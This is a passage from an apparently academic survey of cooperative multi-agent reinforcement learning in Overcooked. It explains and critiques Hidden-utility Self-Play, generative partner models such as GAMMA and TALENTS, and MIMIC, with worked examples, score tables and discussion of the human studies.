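Yu and colleagues designed the Distant Tomato layout to show what goes wrong without such partners. Players can make a soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Either soup is worth 20 points, but one that mixes the two ingredients is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks in 10 steps instead of 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup still earns more per minute.

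The researchers trained an agent in this kitchen by fictitious co-play (FCP). Every self-play partner in its pool had learned to cook only onions, because that maximizes the score, so the agent never practised with a partner that cooked tomatoes. When a partner put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions and spoiled the soup.

A larger pool of similar partners would not help, since they would all cook onions too. Adding random errors would not help either, since a partner who makes occasional mistakes will almost never carry three tomatoes across the kitchen by accident.

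### A game with two rewards

Let R be the game's reward and H the partner's hidden reward. J(π, μ | R) is the total of R that the agent π and the partner μ can expect to collect in one game. The two players now have different goals:

*π maximizes J(π, μ | R), while μ maximizes J(π, μ | H)*

Only the partner observes H. Yu and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can increase its own reward by changing its policy alone. If H equals R, this is ordinary self-play. If H gives a reward for every tomato put in a pot, the partner fetches tomatoes, and the agent earns the most points by helping to finish tomato soups.

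### What the lemma proves

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy μ, meaning one that always responds to the same state with the same probabilities, some hidden reward makes μ part of an equilibrium. Any person who plays this way is therefore acting optimally under some reward.

The proof starts by choosing π as a best response to μ under the game's reward. With π frozen, the agent becomes part of the kitchen, just as the clone did in PPO-BC's training, and the partner faces a single-agent problem. The proof also gives the partner a bonus for unpredictable choices, equal to a number α (the temperature) times the entropy of its action probabilities. The partner's best policy then follows the Boltzmann formula from the previous section, with β equal to 1/α:

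*μ(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)*

So one can work backwards from the person's actual probabilities, first choosing values of Q that produce them. Subtracting the value of whatever comes after an action from its Q value then gives the hidden reward for that action.

For example, suppose that in one state a player chooses tomatoes with probability 0.8 and onions with probability 0.2, and nothing later depends on the choice. At temperature 1, rewards of 0 for tomatoes and ln(0.25), or −1.39, for onions reproduce these probabilities. The exponentials of the rewards are 1 and 0.25, and dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives 0.8 and 0.2. Rewards of 5 and 3.61 would work equally well, because only the difference matters. At temperature 10, the difference would have to be 13.9.

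The entropy bonus ensures that the person's own action probabilities are the only optimal policy under the constructed reward. Without the bonus, the lemma would be trivially true, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. The formula requires every probability to be above zero. If a player never touches tomatoes, the reward for touching them would have to be minus infinity, although a large penalty produces nearly the same behaviour.

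The lemma also doesn't cover people who adapt. A tomato cook who switches to onions after the agent has spoiled two soups acts differently in the same state depending on what happened earlier, so no fixed policy describes this player. Yu and colleagues limit their claim to people who are consistent and don't adapt.

A more basic problem is that the theory can fit any behavior, so it doesn't predict any particular one. The lemma supplies a reward for standing still if a player stands still for five steps, and a reward for walking in circles if the player does that instead. It gives no reason to think that people are more likely to favour tomatoes than to favour walking in circles.

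Yu and colleagues extend the lemma to whole populations. For any mix of fixed human policies, there is a distribution of hidden rewards such that an agent trained on it gets arbitrarily close to the best possible average score. But the proof constructs that distribution from the human policies, so a designer would need to know how everyone plays to follow it. In practice, HSP depends on the designer's guess about which rewards people might have.

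### From game events to a pool of partners

The guess is that people care about events in the kitchen. The hidden reward is a weighted sum:

*H = w₁ · (event 1 happens) + w₂ · (event 2 happens) + …*

For the three onion-only layouts in the study (Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit), Yu and colleagues drew each weight at random from a short list.

| Event | Possible weights |
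|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Taking a finished soup from a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| The game's own reward | 0, 1 |

That allows 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 combinations. Suppose one draw assigns weights of 10 to putting an onion in a pot, −10 to taking a finished soup, 1 to the game's reward and 0 to the rest, and the events count only when the partner causes them. The partner earns 30 for filling a pot. It also gets the game's 20 points when the soup is delivered, but loses 10 if it picks the soup up itself, so it will tend to fill pots and leave the soup to the agent. In half of all draws the game's reward has a weight of zero, so the score adds nothing to the partner's reward.

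HSP then goes through these steps:

1. Draw 36 sets of weights. For each one, train a biased partner on the hidden reward together with a companion that plays for the score. Keep the partner for the pool and drop the companion.
2. Remove 18 of the 36 partners, because different weights often produce nearly the same behavior.
3. Add 18 partners that play for the score. These are six policies trained with MEP, each saved at the start, middle and end of its training.
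4. Train the final agent for the game's reward, with partners drawn at random from the 36 in the pool.

The filter in the second step compares partners by how often each event happens in their games. The distance between two partners is the sum of the differences in their event counts, with each count divided by the largest count for that event in the group. Suppose partner A puts 30 onions in pots per game and delivers no soup, B puts in 28 and also delivers none, and C puts in none but delivers ten soups. A and B are only 0.07 apart, while A and C are 2 apart. The filter starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total distance, so after A it would pick C.

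The final agent has a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier in the game, because the agent can infer the partner's hidden reward only from what the partner does. A partner who walks past the onions to the tomatoes suggests a preference for tomatoes, and the agent can use that information for the rest of the game. During training, a separate network that estimates future reward is also told which partner is playing, but the agent is never told.

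### The cost of training

The appendix lists 10 million steps for each policy in the pool and 100 million for the final agent. The 36 biased partners take 360 million steps, the six score-maximizing policies 60 million and the agent 100 million. The total is 520 million steps, or 1.3 million games, for one agent in one kitchen. The competing methods in the study trained 12 policies for their pools, which comes to 220 million steps by the same count.

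According to the main text, however, each policy trained for 100 million steps. If that includes the pool, the total rises to 4.3 billion steps. The appendix is more specific, but it also describes spreading the pool's extra rewards for useful actions over 100 million steps, which would make little sense in a run of 10 million. Either way, Yu and colleagues call the computation a major limitation.

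Training with such different partners is also unstable. With 50 or 100 games running in parallel, training became erratic and broke down in three of the five layouts. Yu and colleagues explain that each partner pulls the policy in a different direction, so an update based on few games is mostly noise. They settled on 300 parallel games.

### Scores with clones and scripted players

The team compared HSP with FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, a method that rewards the members of a pool for producing different game records. All four used pools of 36. When paired with the clones from 2019, HSP did slightly better than MEP in Asymmetric Advantages, scoring 300 from one position and 217 from the other, against 292 and 203 for MEP. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, HSP and MEP scored within about five points of each other.

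Careful engineering mattered much more than the choice of method in this test. The best published score from the first position in Asymmetric Advantages had been 141, but the team's own versions of FCP, MEP and TrajDiv all scored above 280.

Yu and colleagues argue that clones are a poor test of HSP because they cover only part of how people play. They therefore wrote simple programs with strong preferences, such as one that only puts tomatoes in pots and one that keeps leaving dishes on the counters.

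| Scripted partner | Layout | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts tomatoes in pots | Distant Tomato | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Puts tomatoes in pots, half the time delivers | Distant Tomato | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Puts tomatoes in pots | Many Orders | 282.6 | 225.8 | 259.2 | 317.8 |
| Leaves dishes on counters | Counter Circuit | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |
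| Leaves onions on counters | Coordination Ring | 109.1 | 124.0 | 116.9 | 121.2 |

With the tomato player in Distant Tomato, HSP delivered nearly 14 soups per game, while the other agents delivered about one. None of the scripted players was in HSP's pool, and in a comparison of event counts, they differed more from their nearest neighbours than the biased partners did.

But the designers had anticipated a preference for tomatoes. In Distant Tomato, the weight for taking a tomato was 0, 10 or 20, while the weight for taking an onion was −5, 0 or 5, so a random draw favours tomatoes over onions seven times in nine. During its own training, the agent also got extra reward for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes, and lost reward for putting a tomato in an empty pot. In the other kitchens these extra rewards faded to zero, but here they only fell to half. The appendix lists one set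 of extra rewards for the layout, so the competing agents presumably had the same ones, though their onion-cooking partners would have given them few chances to earn the tomato rewards. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn to follow a preference the designer has thought of, but little evidence about other preferences.

### The study with people

The 60 volunteers each began with an untimed session in which they could try anything. They then ranked the four agents by how helpful they were, before playing scored games, aiming for the highest score they could get. Yu and colleagues consider the rankings more important than the scores because someone with an unusual preference may score badly even with an ideal partner.

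People ranked HSP clearly above the other agents in every layout but Coordination Ring, where they put MEP first. The scores, averaged here over the two starting positions, were less one-sided.

| Layout | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
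| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

(One entry behind the first row may be wrong. The paper gives HSP and TrajDiv exactly the same average and spread from the second position.)

In Counter Circuit, HSP scored about one soup more per game than MEP. It passed onions across the middle counter more often than the other agents, and was the only one that could do so from both sides. This is a little surprising, because none of the six events in the weight table involves a counter. One likely source is the training partner that gets 10 points for every onion it takes from the dispenser. It has to empty its hands before it can take another, so it may leave onions on the counters, where an agent training with it learns to pick them up.

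The Many Orders layout has three pots and accepts onion soup, tomato soup and a soup of one onion and two tomatoes. HSP took an average of 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, while the other agents took between 1.3 and 2.0 and mostly used the pot in front of them. Using the middle pot more gave HSP about three extra soups per game.

In Distant Tomato, the kitchen built to show the method's strength, HSP had the lowest average score of the four agents. The scores varied by 60 to 80 points around each average, so the gap could be chance, but there was no sign of a gain either. This is probably because the volunteers had been told to score as high as possible, which meant cooking onions. When people did prefer onions, HSP scored 340 and FCP 344. The agents did behave differently when a pot already held tomatoes. HSP correctly added a tomato 1.4 times per game, and the others never did. HSP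 added the wrong ingredient 0.21 times per game, compared with about 0.4 for the others.

Volunteers in Coordination Ring complained most about agents getting in their way. As soon as a pot was full, the FCP and TrajDiv agents took a plate and waited beside it. When blocked, they neither stepped aside nor went the other way round. Yu and colleagues report that only the HSP agent made way.

These results leave some doubt about why HSP works. Its clearest gains with people came from passing onions and using a neglected pot, neither of which has much to do with unusual preferences. Partners with odd rewards leave things in odd places and stand where a good player would not, so the agent practises in many more situations. According to Gessler and colleagues, this variety is what self-play agents mostly lack. HSP may therefore help even with people who have no bias. A fair test would compare HSP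 with training on a pool of partners that reaches equally varied states without hidden preferences, but Yu and colleagues did not run one.

### Which parts of the pool matter

The researchers also changed the make-up of the pool and tested the resulting agents with clones. The scores are again averages over both positions.

| Pool | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
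| 18 filtered biased partners + 18 score-maximizing | 259 | 160 | 107 |
| 36 unfiltered biased partners | 264 | 158 | 97 |
| 36 unfiltered biased partners + 18 score-maximizing | 260 | 139 | 84 |

Yu and colleagues conclude from the last row that near-duplicate partners harm the agent. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because the pool in the middle row also contains unfiltered partners, yet the agent trained with it lost only two points in Coordination Ring. Adding 18 competent partners to an unfiltered pool made the agent worse, although adding them to a filtered pool seems to help in Counter Circuit.

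Pool size is not an obvious cause, because FCP, MEP and TrajDiv scored about the same with pools of 72 as with pools of 36. The balance between biased and competent partners may matter, or the larger mixed pool may need more training than the others. The comparison does support the full recipe, at least with clones, because it did best in Counter Circuit and about as well as any other version elsewhere.

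### Later tests of HSP

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest retest as part of *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. They collected valid data from 145 people, each of whom played one-minute games with seven agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Nearly half of them had played the original video game, compared with almost none of the volunteers in the 2023 HSP study.

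In Counter Circuit, HSP again ranked first among the five methods in the main comparison, ahead of FCP and MEP, but in Coordination Ring it ranked third, behind both. These results match the earlier study well. With clones as partners, HSP had ranked only third in Counter Circuit, so a designer who relied on clones would not have chosen the agent that did best with people.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran 27 simulated comparisons, covering nine kitchens and three pool sizes. HSP ranked first in 48 per cent of them and MEP in 30 per cent. But the test partners had hidden rewards built from kitchen events, much like the partners HSP trains with. The same paper warns that tests are unreliable when training and test partners come from the same method, and the warning applies here.

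Their test partners do differ from HSP's in useful ways. The game's own reward always has some weight, at most three events have a non-zero weight, and partners who cannot complete a single delivery when paired with their best response are discarded. These rules remove saboteurs, which HSP's random draws can produce. In Distant Tomato, for example, HSP's partners could earn 10 points for ruining a soup.

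Wang, Zhang and colleagues also select partners differently, by comparing the best responses to them. HSP's filter keeps partners who behave differently from each other, but two such partners may need the same help. For example, an agent that does all the deliveries can suit both somebody who loves filling pots and somebody who hates delivering soup. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measure the similarity between every pair of best responses and calculate the determinant of the resulting matrix. For two partners whose best responses have similarity c, where identical responses score 1, the determinant is 1 − c², which is zero if the same response suits both. Choosing partners this way gave a more varied set of best responses than choosing them by their own behavior.

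HSP did worse in a smaller retest. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had 36 people play eight games of Coordination Ring in a row with each of four agents. Their version of HSP averaged 40.5 points, the lowest of the four, while MEP averaged 53.0. Only five of the 36 named HSP as the best partner.

The absolute scores are far below the original study's 187, so the set-ups must differ a good deal, and a reimplemented method often does worse than the original. Still, none of the three studies found an advantage for HSP when playing with people in Coordination Ring. The kitchen is small and leaves little room for personal preferences other than which direction to walk, and HSP has no event for that. Counter Circuit allows more ways to divide the work, and both studies that looked for an advantage there found one.

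### Newer methods with varied rewards

CooT, the winning agent in that smaller study, was built from the same pool of hidden rewards. HSP trains each biased partner together with a companion that plays for the score, then discards the companion. Wang, Chuang and colleagues kept the companions because each one is an example of how to play with a particular kind of person. They recorded games by 36 such pairs and trained a network to predict the companion's action from the current state and up to five earlier games with the same partner.

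CooT averaged 63.5 points with people, and half of them named it the best partner. With simulated partners who had hidden rewards, it averaged 68.8 over five kitchens, compared with 56.2 for HSP. HSP was slightly ahead in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but CooT scored nearly twice as much as HSP in Bothway Coordination, where the players pass ingredients in both directions. Both agents learned from the same partners, so HSP's way of training the final agent seems not to make full use of them. The variety of partners also matters, since CooT's score in Coordination Ring fell by 24 per cent when the team cut the number of training partners from 36 to 12.

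In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) varied rewards in a harder version of the game, in which orders expire and food can burn. One partner might get extra reward for boiling rice and another for washing dishes. They trained 12 such partner policies, saved each at three stages, and combined their games with games by FCP and MEP partners. Their method, TALENTS, learns from these games to recognize a handful of partner types.

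In a study with 119 participants, TALENTS scored significantly higher than an agent trained directly with a pool of partners, and higher than the generative method of Liang and colleagues. The design matches that of *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment. The study did not include HSP. It also did not have people play with versions of TALENTS trained with and without the reward-varied partners, so its results don't establish how much those partners contributed.

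### Who chooses the rewards

All of these methods need someone to list the events. Distant Tomato needed 11 weights instead of six, including separate ones for placements that keep a soup valuable and placements that ruin it. HSP tried 36 of the 34,992 possible combinations, or about one in a thousand, compared with up to one in six in the onion-only kitchens. A longer list covers more kinds of people, but a random search samples them more sparsely unless the designer favours weights for preferences that seem likely, as Yu and colleagues did with tomatoes.

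Writing the list of events also requires someone who knows the task well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that it is hard to list every relevant event by hand, and that the events chosen may not represent the partners an agent will meet. They suggest that language models could propose rewards instead.

The weights could be estimated from recordings of human play. Yu and colleagues mention extracting a distribution of rewards from human data as future work, mainly to save computation, but the later projects described here still used hand-chosen weights. For each recorded player, the method would find the weights under which a trained partner produces the same event counts. A player who filled most of the pots but delivered few soups would get a high weight for onions and a low one for deliveries. The agent would then practise with partners whose preferences occur roughly as often as they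 do among people, whereas HSP treats every combination as equally likely.

The hidden reward is hard to infer because many rewards fit the same games. A player who never delivers soup may dislike delivering, prefer filling pots, or have had a teammate who always got to the soup first. If a new teammate left the soup alone, a player who dislikes delivering would let it sit, while one whose old teammate was faster would fetch it. Recordings of the same player with several teammates could separate these cases.

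## Learning a generative model of many partners

A generative model of partners learns from game records how players differ, then produces new simulated players who differ in similar ways. The designer needs many game records but doesn't have to list the kitchen events that players might care about. The main example in Overcooked is GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation), which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024. GAMMA can learn from human games, from games between simulated partners, or from both.

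### Why one clone mixes two habits

Suppose half of all players in Counter Circuit always carry onions clockwise around the central counter, and the other half always go counterclockwise. A player who has just taken an onion is facing the dispenser, so the state of the kitchen doesn't show which way that player usually goes. A clone without memory, trained on everyone's games, therefore chooses a direction anew for each onion, with probability 0.5 for each. It would go the same way on ten trips in a row, as every real player does, in only 2 games out of 1,024.

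Suppose the network receives, along with the state, a number z that is negative for clockwise players and positive for counterclockwise players. It can then put nearly all its probability on going clockwise when z is negative and counterclockwise when z is positive. To simulate a player, the designer draws z once and keeps it for the whole game. Half of the simulated players then go clockwise on every trip and half go counterclockwise, as people do.

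The clone learns only the average over z:

*μ(a | s) = ∫ μ(a | s, z) · p(z) dz*

Here p(z) is how common each z is among players. The average is correct for any single trip, but using it for a whole game is the same as drawing a new z before every trip.

Laidlaw and Dragan's policy distribution also keeps a latent variable fixed for a game, but it learns what the variable means from the game's reward. GAMMA learns this from records with unlabelled players, so it has to infer its latent variable z for each game while still learning what z represents.

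### The encoder and the decoder

Liang and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder takes a game record and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 16 numbers, which together define a small region of possible codes for the player. The decoder takes a code z drawn from that region, along with everything the player has seen and done so far, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. The encoder can use the whole game because it only describes finished play, but the decoder can't use later steps because it will have to choose actions during new games.

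The researchers cut the training records to 100 steps to make the networks' memory easier to train. A pair that scores 100 points in an ordinary 400-step game serves five soups, so a 100-step piece would contain only one or two. A piece that short may be enough to show which way someone walks, but it is probably not enough to show who prefers to deliver.

When the records come from a simulated pool, Liang and colleagues pair the policies equally often and record 100,000 games, using 70 per cent for training and the rest for checking. Their FCP pool contains 24 policies: eight self-play agents, each saved at three stages of training. Counting the two cooking positions separately gives 576 pairings, with about 174 games each. The 2019 human recordings contain 12 to 17 games per kitchen.

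### What each term of the objective does

Training adjusts both networks to maximize the average, over all the recorded games τ, of

*E[ Σ_t ln p(a_t | z, past) ] − β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )*

Here q(z | τ) is the encoder's distribution over codes for the game, and E is the average over codes drawn from it. p is the probability the decoder gives to a_t, the action the player took at step t. N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution, here over 16 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

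Liang and colleagues print a plus sign before β, which must be a mistake, because a plus would reward the encoder for moving its codes as far as possible from the standard normal distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues, who reuse the model, print a minus sign, and so do Li and colleagues for a similar model.

The first term rewards the decoder for predicting the player's actions. It is the clone's cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed, except that the decoder also conditions on z and the past. In the invented example, the clone without memory has a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) for each choice of direction, or about 6.9 over ten trips, while a decoder that can read the direction from z has almost no loss.

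The second term keeps the codes close to the standard normal, so that a designer can later draw new codes from it. Without this term, the encoder could scatter the codes anywhere, and a random z would usually land far from any recorded game. For one number with mean m and standard deviation s, the KL divergence is

*½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)*

This penalty is zero when m = 0 and s = 1, in which case the number carries no information about the game. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14 gives a penalty of about 2. The penalty grows as the encoder describes a game more precisely.

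The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty for storing information in z, and its value matters more when the decoder has a memory. Using z to distinguish two equally common directions adds an average penalty of at least 0.69 per game before weighting, which is worthwhile if it reduces the prediction loss by 6.9. But once GAMMA's decoder has seen the first trip, it can predict the rest without z, so its prediction loss for the whole game without z is only about 0.69. At β = 1, the penalty then cancels the reduction in prediction loss, and using z has no net benefit. If the decoder ignored z, the simulated players would still be consistent, but the designer could no longer choose between them. With β below 1, using z lowers the overall loss.

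Liang and colleagues raise β steadily from 0 towards 1 and choose a version of the model with a KL divergence of about 32, or 7 for one pool in Forced Coordination. Identifying one of 24 equally common policies would take only ln 24, or 3.2. The rest must either describe other details of the game, such as where a player hesitated, or come from codes that don't fill the standard normal evenly. Uneven codes would be a problem because some random draws would land in gaps where the decoder had no examples. Chaudhary and colleagues found that a higher β made the model generate better actions in a much simpler game, which fits this concern.

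### Training an agent with decoded partners

With the model finished, Liang and colleagues draw a new z from the standard normal at the start of each training game. The decoder plays that game as the agent's partner, using the same z throughout. The agent trains with PPO, and its goal is:

*Choose π to maximise the average of J(π, μ_z), where z is a random draw from N(0, I).*

Here μ_z is the decoder with its code fixed at z. As with PPO-BC, the partner is part of the agent's environment, but that environment now differs slightly in every game. The agent never sees z and, like HSP's final agent, has to infer its partner's style from the game so far.

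An agent trained with a simulated pool's generative model plays 100 million steps. At 400 steps per game, that is 250,000 games, each with a different code. If the agent trained directly with the FCP pool, it would play about 10,000 games with each of the 24 partners. Training one agent takes about a day.

Liang and colleagues can run the same procedure on a model trained only on human games, and the agent then trains for 150 million steps. They warn that this model is brittle because, with so few games, it drifts as ordinary behavior-cloned models do.

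### Moving the draws towards people

A model trained on 100,000 simulated games is less brittle, but many of its partners may play like nobody in particular. Human-adaptive sampling uses a small set of human games to choose which part of the model the agent trains with:

1. Run the encoder on each human game to get its code.
2. Average the codes to get a mean, z̄.
3. Draw training partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I).

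Liang and colleagues also fine-tune the model, continuing its training on the human games so that the decoder's actions become more like people's.

Suppose z is a single number, and higher values mean a player leaves more onions on the counter for their partner. A draw from the standard normal is above 0.5 about 31 per cent of the time. If the human games have an average code of 1.5, a draw from the normal shifted to that average is above 0.5 about 84 per cent of the time. So the agent spends most of its practice with partners who pass onions, even before fine-tuning.

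The paper describes finding the normal distribution that best explains the human codes, but its method estimates only the mean. The variance stays at 1 regardless of how much people differ. If the human codes have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 95 per cent of people fall between 0.9 and 2.1, but only 45 per cent of the simulated partners do, so the agent spends more than half its games with partners outside the usual human range.

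The method does worse when people fall into two groups. If the clockwise players are at −1.5 and the counterclockwise players are at 1.5, their average is zero, so human-adaptive sampling changes nothing, and 38 per cent of the draws land within 0.5 of zero, where there are no people. Averaging the codes produces the same error as the clone. A fixed variance also treats the 16 numbers as independent, so it can't represent a tendency for people who fill many pots to deliver few soups.

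Keeping the method this simple makes sense because a dozen games can give a rough estimate of 16 means, but describing the spread fully would take another 136 numbers (16 variances and 120 covariances). A wide spread also offers some protection, since the people an agent meets later will differ from those in the recordings. Drawing z close to the code of a randomly chosen human game would keep two groups apart without estimating any variances, but Liang and colleagues did not try this.

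### Tests with the held-out clone

Liang and colleagues tested GAMMA on the five original layouts and a new one, Multi-strategy Counter, which adds tomatoes to Counter Circuit. In the new layout, players can make onion or tomato soup, and the wrong ingredient can ruin a soup, so each player has to work out what the other is making.

The researchers built generative models from three kinds of simulated partner pool: FCP, MEP and CoMeDi. CoMeDi trains policies to score well with themselves but badly with each other, so that they develop different conventions. It also guards against policies that get low scores through sabotage. For each pool, the researchers trained one agent directly with the policies and another with a generative model of their games, then paired each agent with a held-out clone.

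The generative model did at least as well in all 18 combinations of pool and layout. The gains were largest in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, which allow the most ways of working together. The paper shows the scores only in charts.

Both agents in each comparison depended on the same pool, so the gain must come from how the method used it, but it is less clear which part of the method helped. The new codes may have produced useful new partners. The agent may also have benefited from the decoder's errors in imitating the pool, which would put it in unfamiliar situations, much as random actions do in E3T. Liang and colleagues did not report training an agent only with codes from the pool's own games, which would help separate the two explanations.

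While developing TALENTS, Li and colleagues independently compared FCP, MEP and reward-varied pools in their harder version of the game, where orders expire. They trained agents on each pool, then paired them with 12 new simulated partners that each preferred certain tasks.

| Layout | Trained directly with the pool | GAMMA | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 387 | 418 | 461 |
| Hallway | 232 | 377 | 688 |
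| Forced Coordination | 70 | 41 | 28 |
| Ring | 90 | 454 | 547 |
| Average | 195 | 323 | 431 |

GAMMA beat direct training in three of the four kitchens but lost in Forced Coordination. Li and colleagues suggest that it lost because each cook there has a fixed role, and practice with many kinds of partner, including unhelpful ones, makes an agent less precise in its own role. GAMMA did not lose in Liang and colleagues' version of that kitchen, so the recipes or the test partners may explain the difference.

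The held-out clone was less informative about models that used human data. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with human-adaptive sampling learned faster than PPO-BC but did not reach a higher final score. Liang and colleagues had expected this because PPO-BC has an advantage with clones. With new self-play agents as partners, the human-adaptive agent did better than PPO-BC. It also had the highest average score in both kitchens when 80 people played with the agents.

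That agent came from a model in which the researchers had fine-tuned only the decoder. When they fine-tuned the encoder as well, the resulting agent did very well in Counter Circuit but poorly in Multi-strategy Counter in an early round of tests with people. Liang and colleagues blame a shortage of human games, with 11 available for training in Multi-strategy Counter and 37 in Counter Circuit. However, their description of the data lists 38 games for Multi-strategy Counter and 15 for Counter Circuit. The Counter Circuit games are three times as long, so the two sets are similar in size, at about 15,000 and 18,000 steps. Overfitting is still a likely cause, because a stronger KL penalty later brought full fine-tuning up to about the level of decoder-only fine-tuning.

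### A pool with no tomato cooks

All the policies in the CoMeDi pool for Multi-strategy Counter made onion soup, and none cooked tomatoes. According to Liang and colleagues, this is because CoMeDi's training does not favour having both onion cooks and tomato cooks in one pool. Together, the two types can leave the kitchen in a state from which they can't recover.

The generative model trained on this pool's games did not produce partners that cook with tomatoes either, and the agent trained with it never learned to use them. Liang and colleagues describe this problem as "garbage in, garbage out". The agent still scored somewhat better with people than one trained directly with the pool, but both did badly.

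The training objective explains this failure. If nobody in the records picks up a tomato, the first term pushes the probability of doing so towards zero for every code in the data. Blending two players who almost never pick up tomatoes produces another who almost never does. Shifting the mean of the sampled codes wouldn't help, because no part of the latent space represents cooking tomatoes. The encoder would have to give a human who cooks tomatoes the code of a player who cooks onions. Fine-tuning on human games could add the missing behavior if enough of the recorded people used tomatoes.

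HSP could produce a tomato cook without any example of one, but only if the designer had listed tomatoes among the possible rewards.

### What lies between two simulated partners

Liang and colleagues argue that their model produces partners beyond those in the pool by interpolating between the codes of known players. They expect real people to be more likely to fall within this wider range than to match one of the original policies.

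Whether a partner halfway between two others is realistic depends on how the two differ. A player who delivers half the soups is halfway between one who delivers them all and one who delivers none, and many people probably play that way. But there is no halfway point between walking clockwise and walking counterclockwise. A decoder given a code in the middle will at best produce a partner that picks one direction and keeps to it, and at worst one that hesitates at every corner. A partner halfway between an onion cook and a tomato cook might put both ingredients in the same pot, which few people would do intentionally.

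Plots of the latent space are the paper's main evidence for interpolation. Liang and colleagues placed each agent on a plot by having it play a game with a copy of itself, running the encoder on the record, and reducing the encoder's 16 output numbers to two with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points close together. Partners from the generative model spread over a larger area than the simulated pool did. On human data, the clone covered only part of the area that people covered, while the generative model covered more. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' comparison of how clones and people divided the work.

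The plots are weak evidence that the new partners are human-like, because the same model generates the partners and encodes their play for the plots. If the decoder plays according to a code, the encoder should recover roughly that code, so a wide range of random codes will produce a wide spread of points whether or not anyone plays that way. The area the points cover is also hard to interpret, since t-SNE does not preserve distances between dissimilar points.

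Chaudhary and colleagues later tested what a generative model produces between its training examples. They used a game with a single move, in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the reward in that cell. They trained the model on four CoMeDi policies with a code of only two numbers, then varied the code across its range. As the code changed, the model switched between the policies it had learned. It produced no bad play in between, which is reassuring, but it produced no new policies either. New mixtures could still appear in a game with hundreds of moves, because a single choice of cell leaves little to blend.

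In Overcooked, at least some codes in the latent space produce useless partners. When Chaudhary and colleagues searched a model for codes that would lower the agent's score, one of the partners they found stood still in a corner. Random draws may rarely produce this partner, but training a model on games between cooperative policies doesn't guarantee that every code will produce a cooperative player.

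TALENTS partly avoids unrealistic blends. Li and colleagues train a variational autoencoder on simulated games, sort its codes into clusters, fit a normal distribution to each cluster, and draw partners from these distributions. In the invented case, this would give one cluster of clockwise players and one of counterclockwise players, with few draws in between. However, the method may miss a person whose style falls between two clusters. TALENTS also trains its decoder to predict several future actions, which makes the code reflect a player's longer-term intent, according to *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*.

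A more convincing check would compare generated partners with people using a measure that does not come from the model, such as how often they deliver soup or which way they walk. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) compares its partners with real players in a different task, where neither player can succeed alone. It builds these partners from known limits on human perception and movement, without a generative model. They behaved roughly as the real players did but varied less. A set of partners can therefore resemble people on average and still not represent many of the people an agent will meet.

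### A model of changing intentions

TALENTS and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* both learned only from simulated games, although the second paper notes that human games could be used instead. A newer method, MIMIC, learns from recorded demonstrations. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) start from the same objection as Liang and colleagues, that ordinary behavior cloning blurs the differences between people.

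Their latent variable m represents a short verbal description of what the player is trying to do, which they call inner speech:

*p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, m) · p(m | s) dm*

This is the same kind of average as in the clockwise example, but m can change during a game. MIMIC learns this average in three steps. First, a vision-language model, which takes images and text, describes the behavior in the demonstrations. A variational autoencoder then learns to generate a coded description from a player's recent states and actions. Finally, a diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an action through a series of small corrections, given the current state and description.

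During play, MIMIC generates a new description at fixed intervals and keeps it until the next one, so it can represent someone who fills pots for a while and then switches to delivering. GAMMA's code stays the same for the whole game, so its decoder has to produce any such change from its memory of earlier steps. But if MIMIC's new descriptions depended too little on what the player had been doing, its simulated player would keep switching plans, like the clone that chooses at random for every onion.

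Words also make the model easier to control. A designer who wants a partner that leaves onions on the counter can describe that behavior to MIMIC. With GAMMA, the designer would first have to find out which of the 16 numbers affect it. The descriptions are still a vision-language model's account of what people did, and nobody knows whether the players had the intentions it describes.

In Overcooked, Trivedi and colleagues paired MIMIC with clones of human players and found that it consistently scored higher than agents made with other cloning methods. MIMIC itself was the agent in these tests, so they resemble the 2019 tests of the imitation agent more than those of PPO-BC or GAMMA. Training an agent by reinforcement learning with MIMIC as its partner would allow a closer comparison with GAMMA and test whether the extra variety in MIMIC's play is useful practice.

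## Choosing partners during training and adapting to them during play

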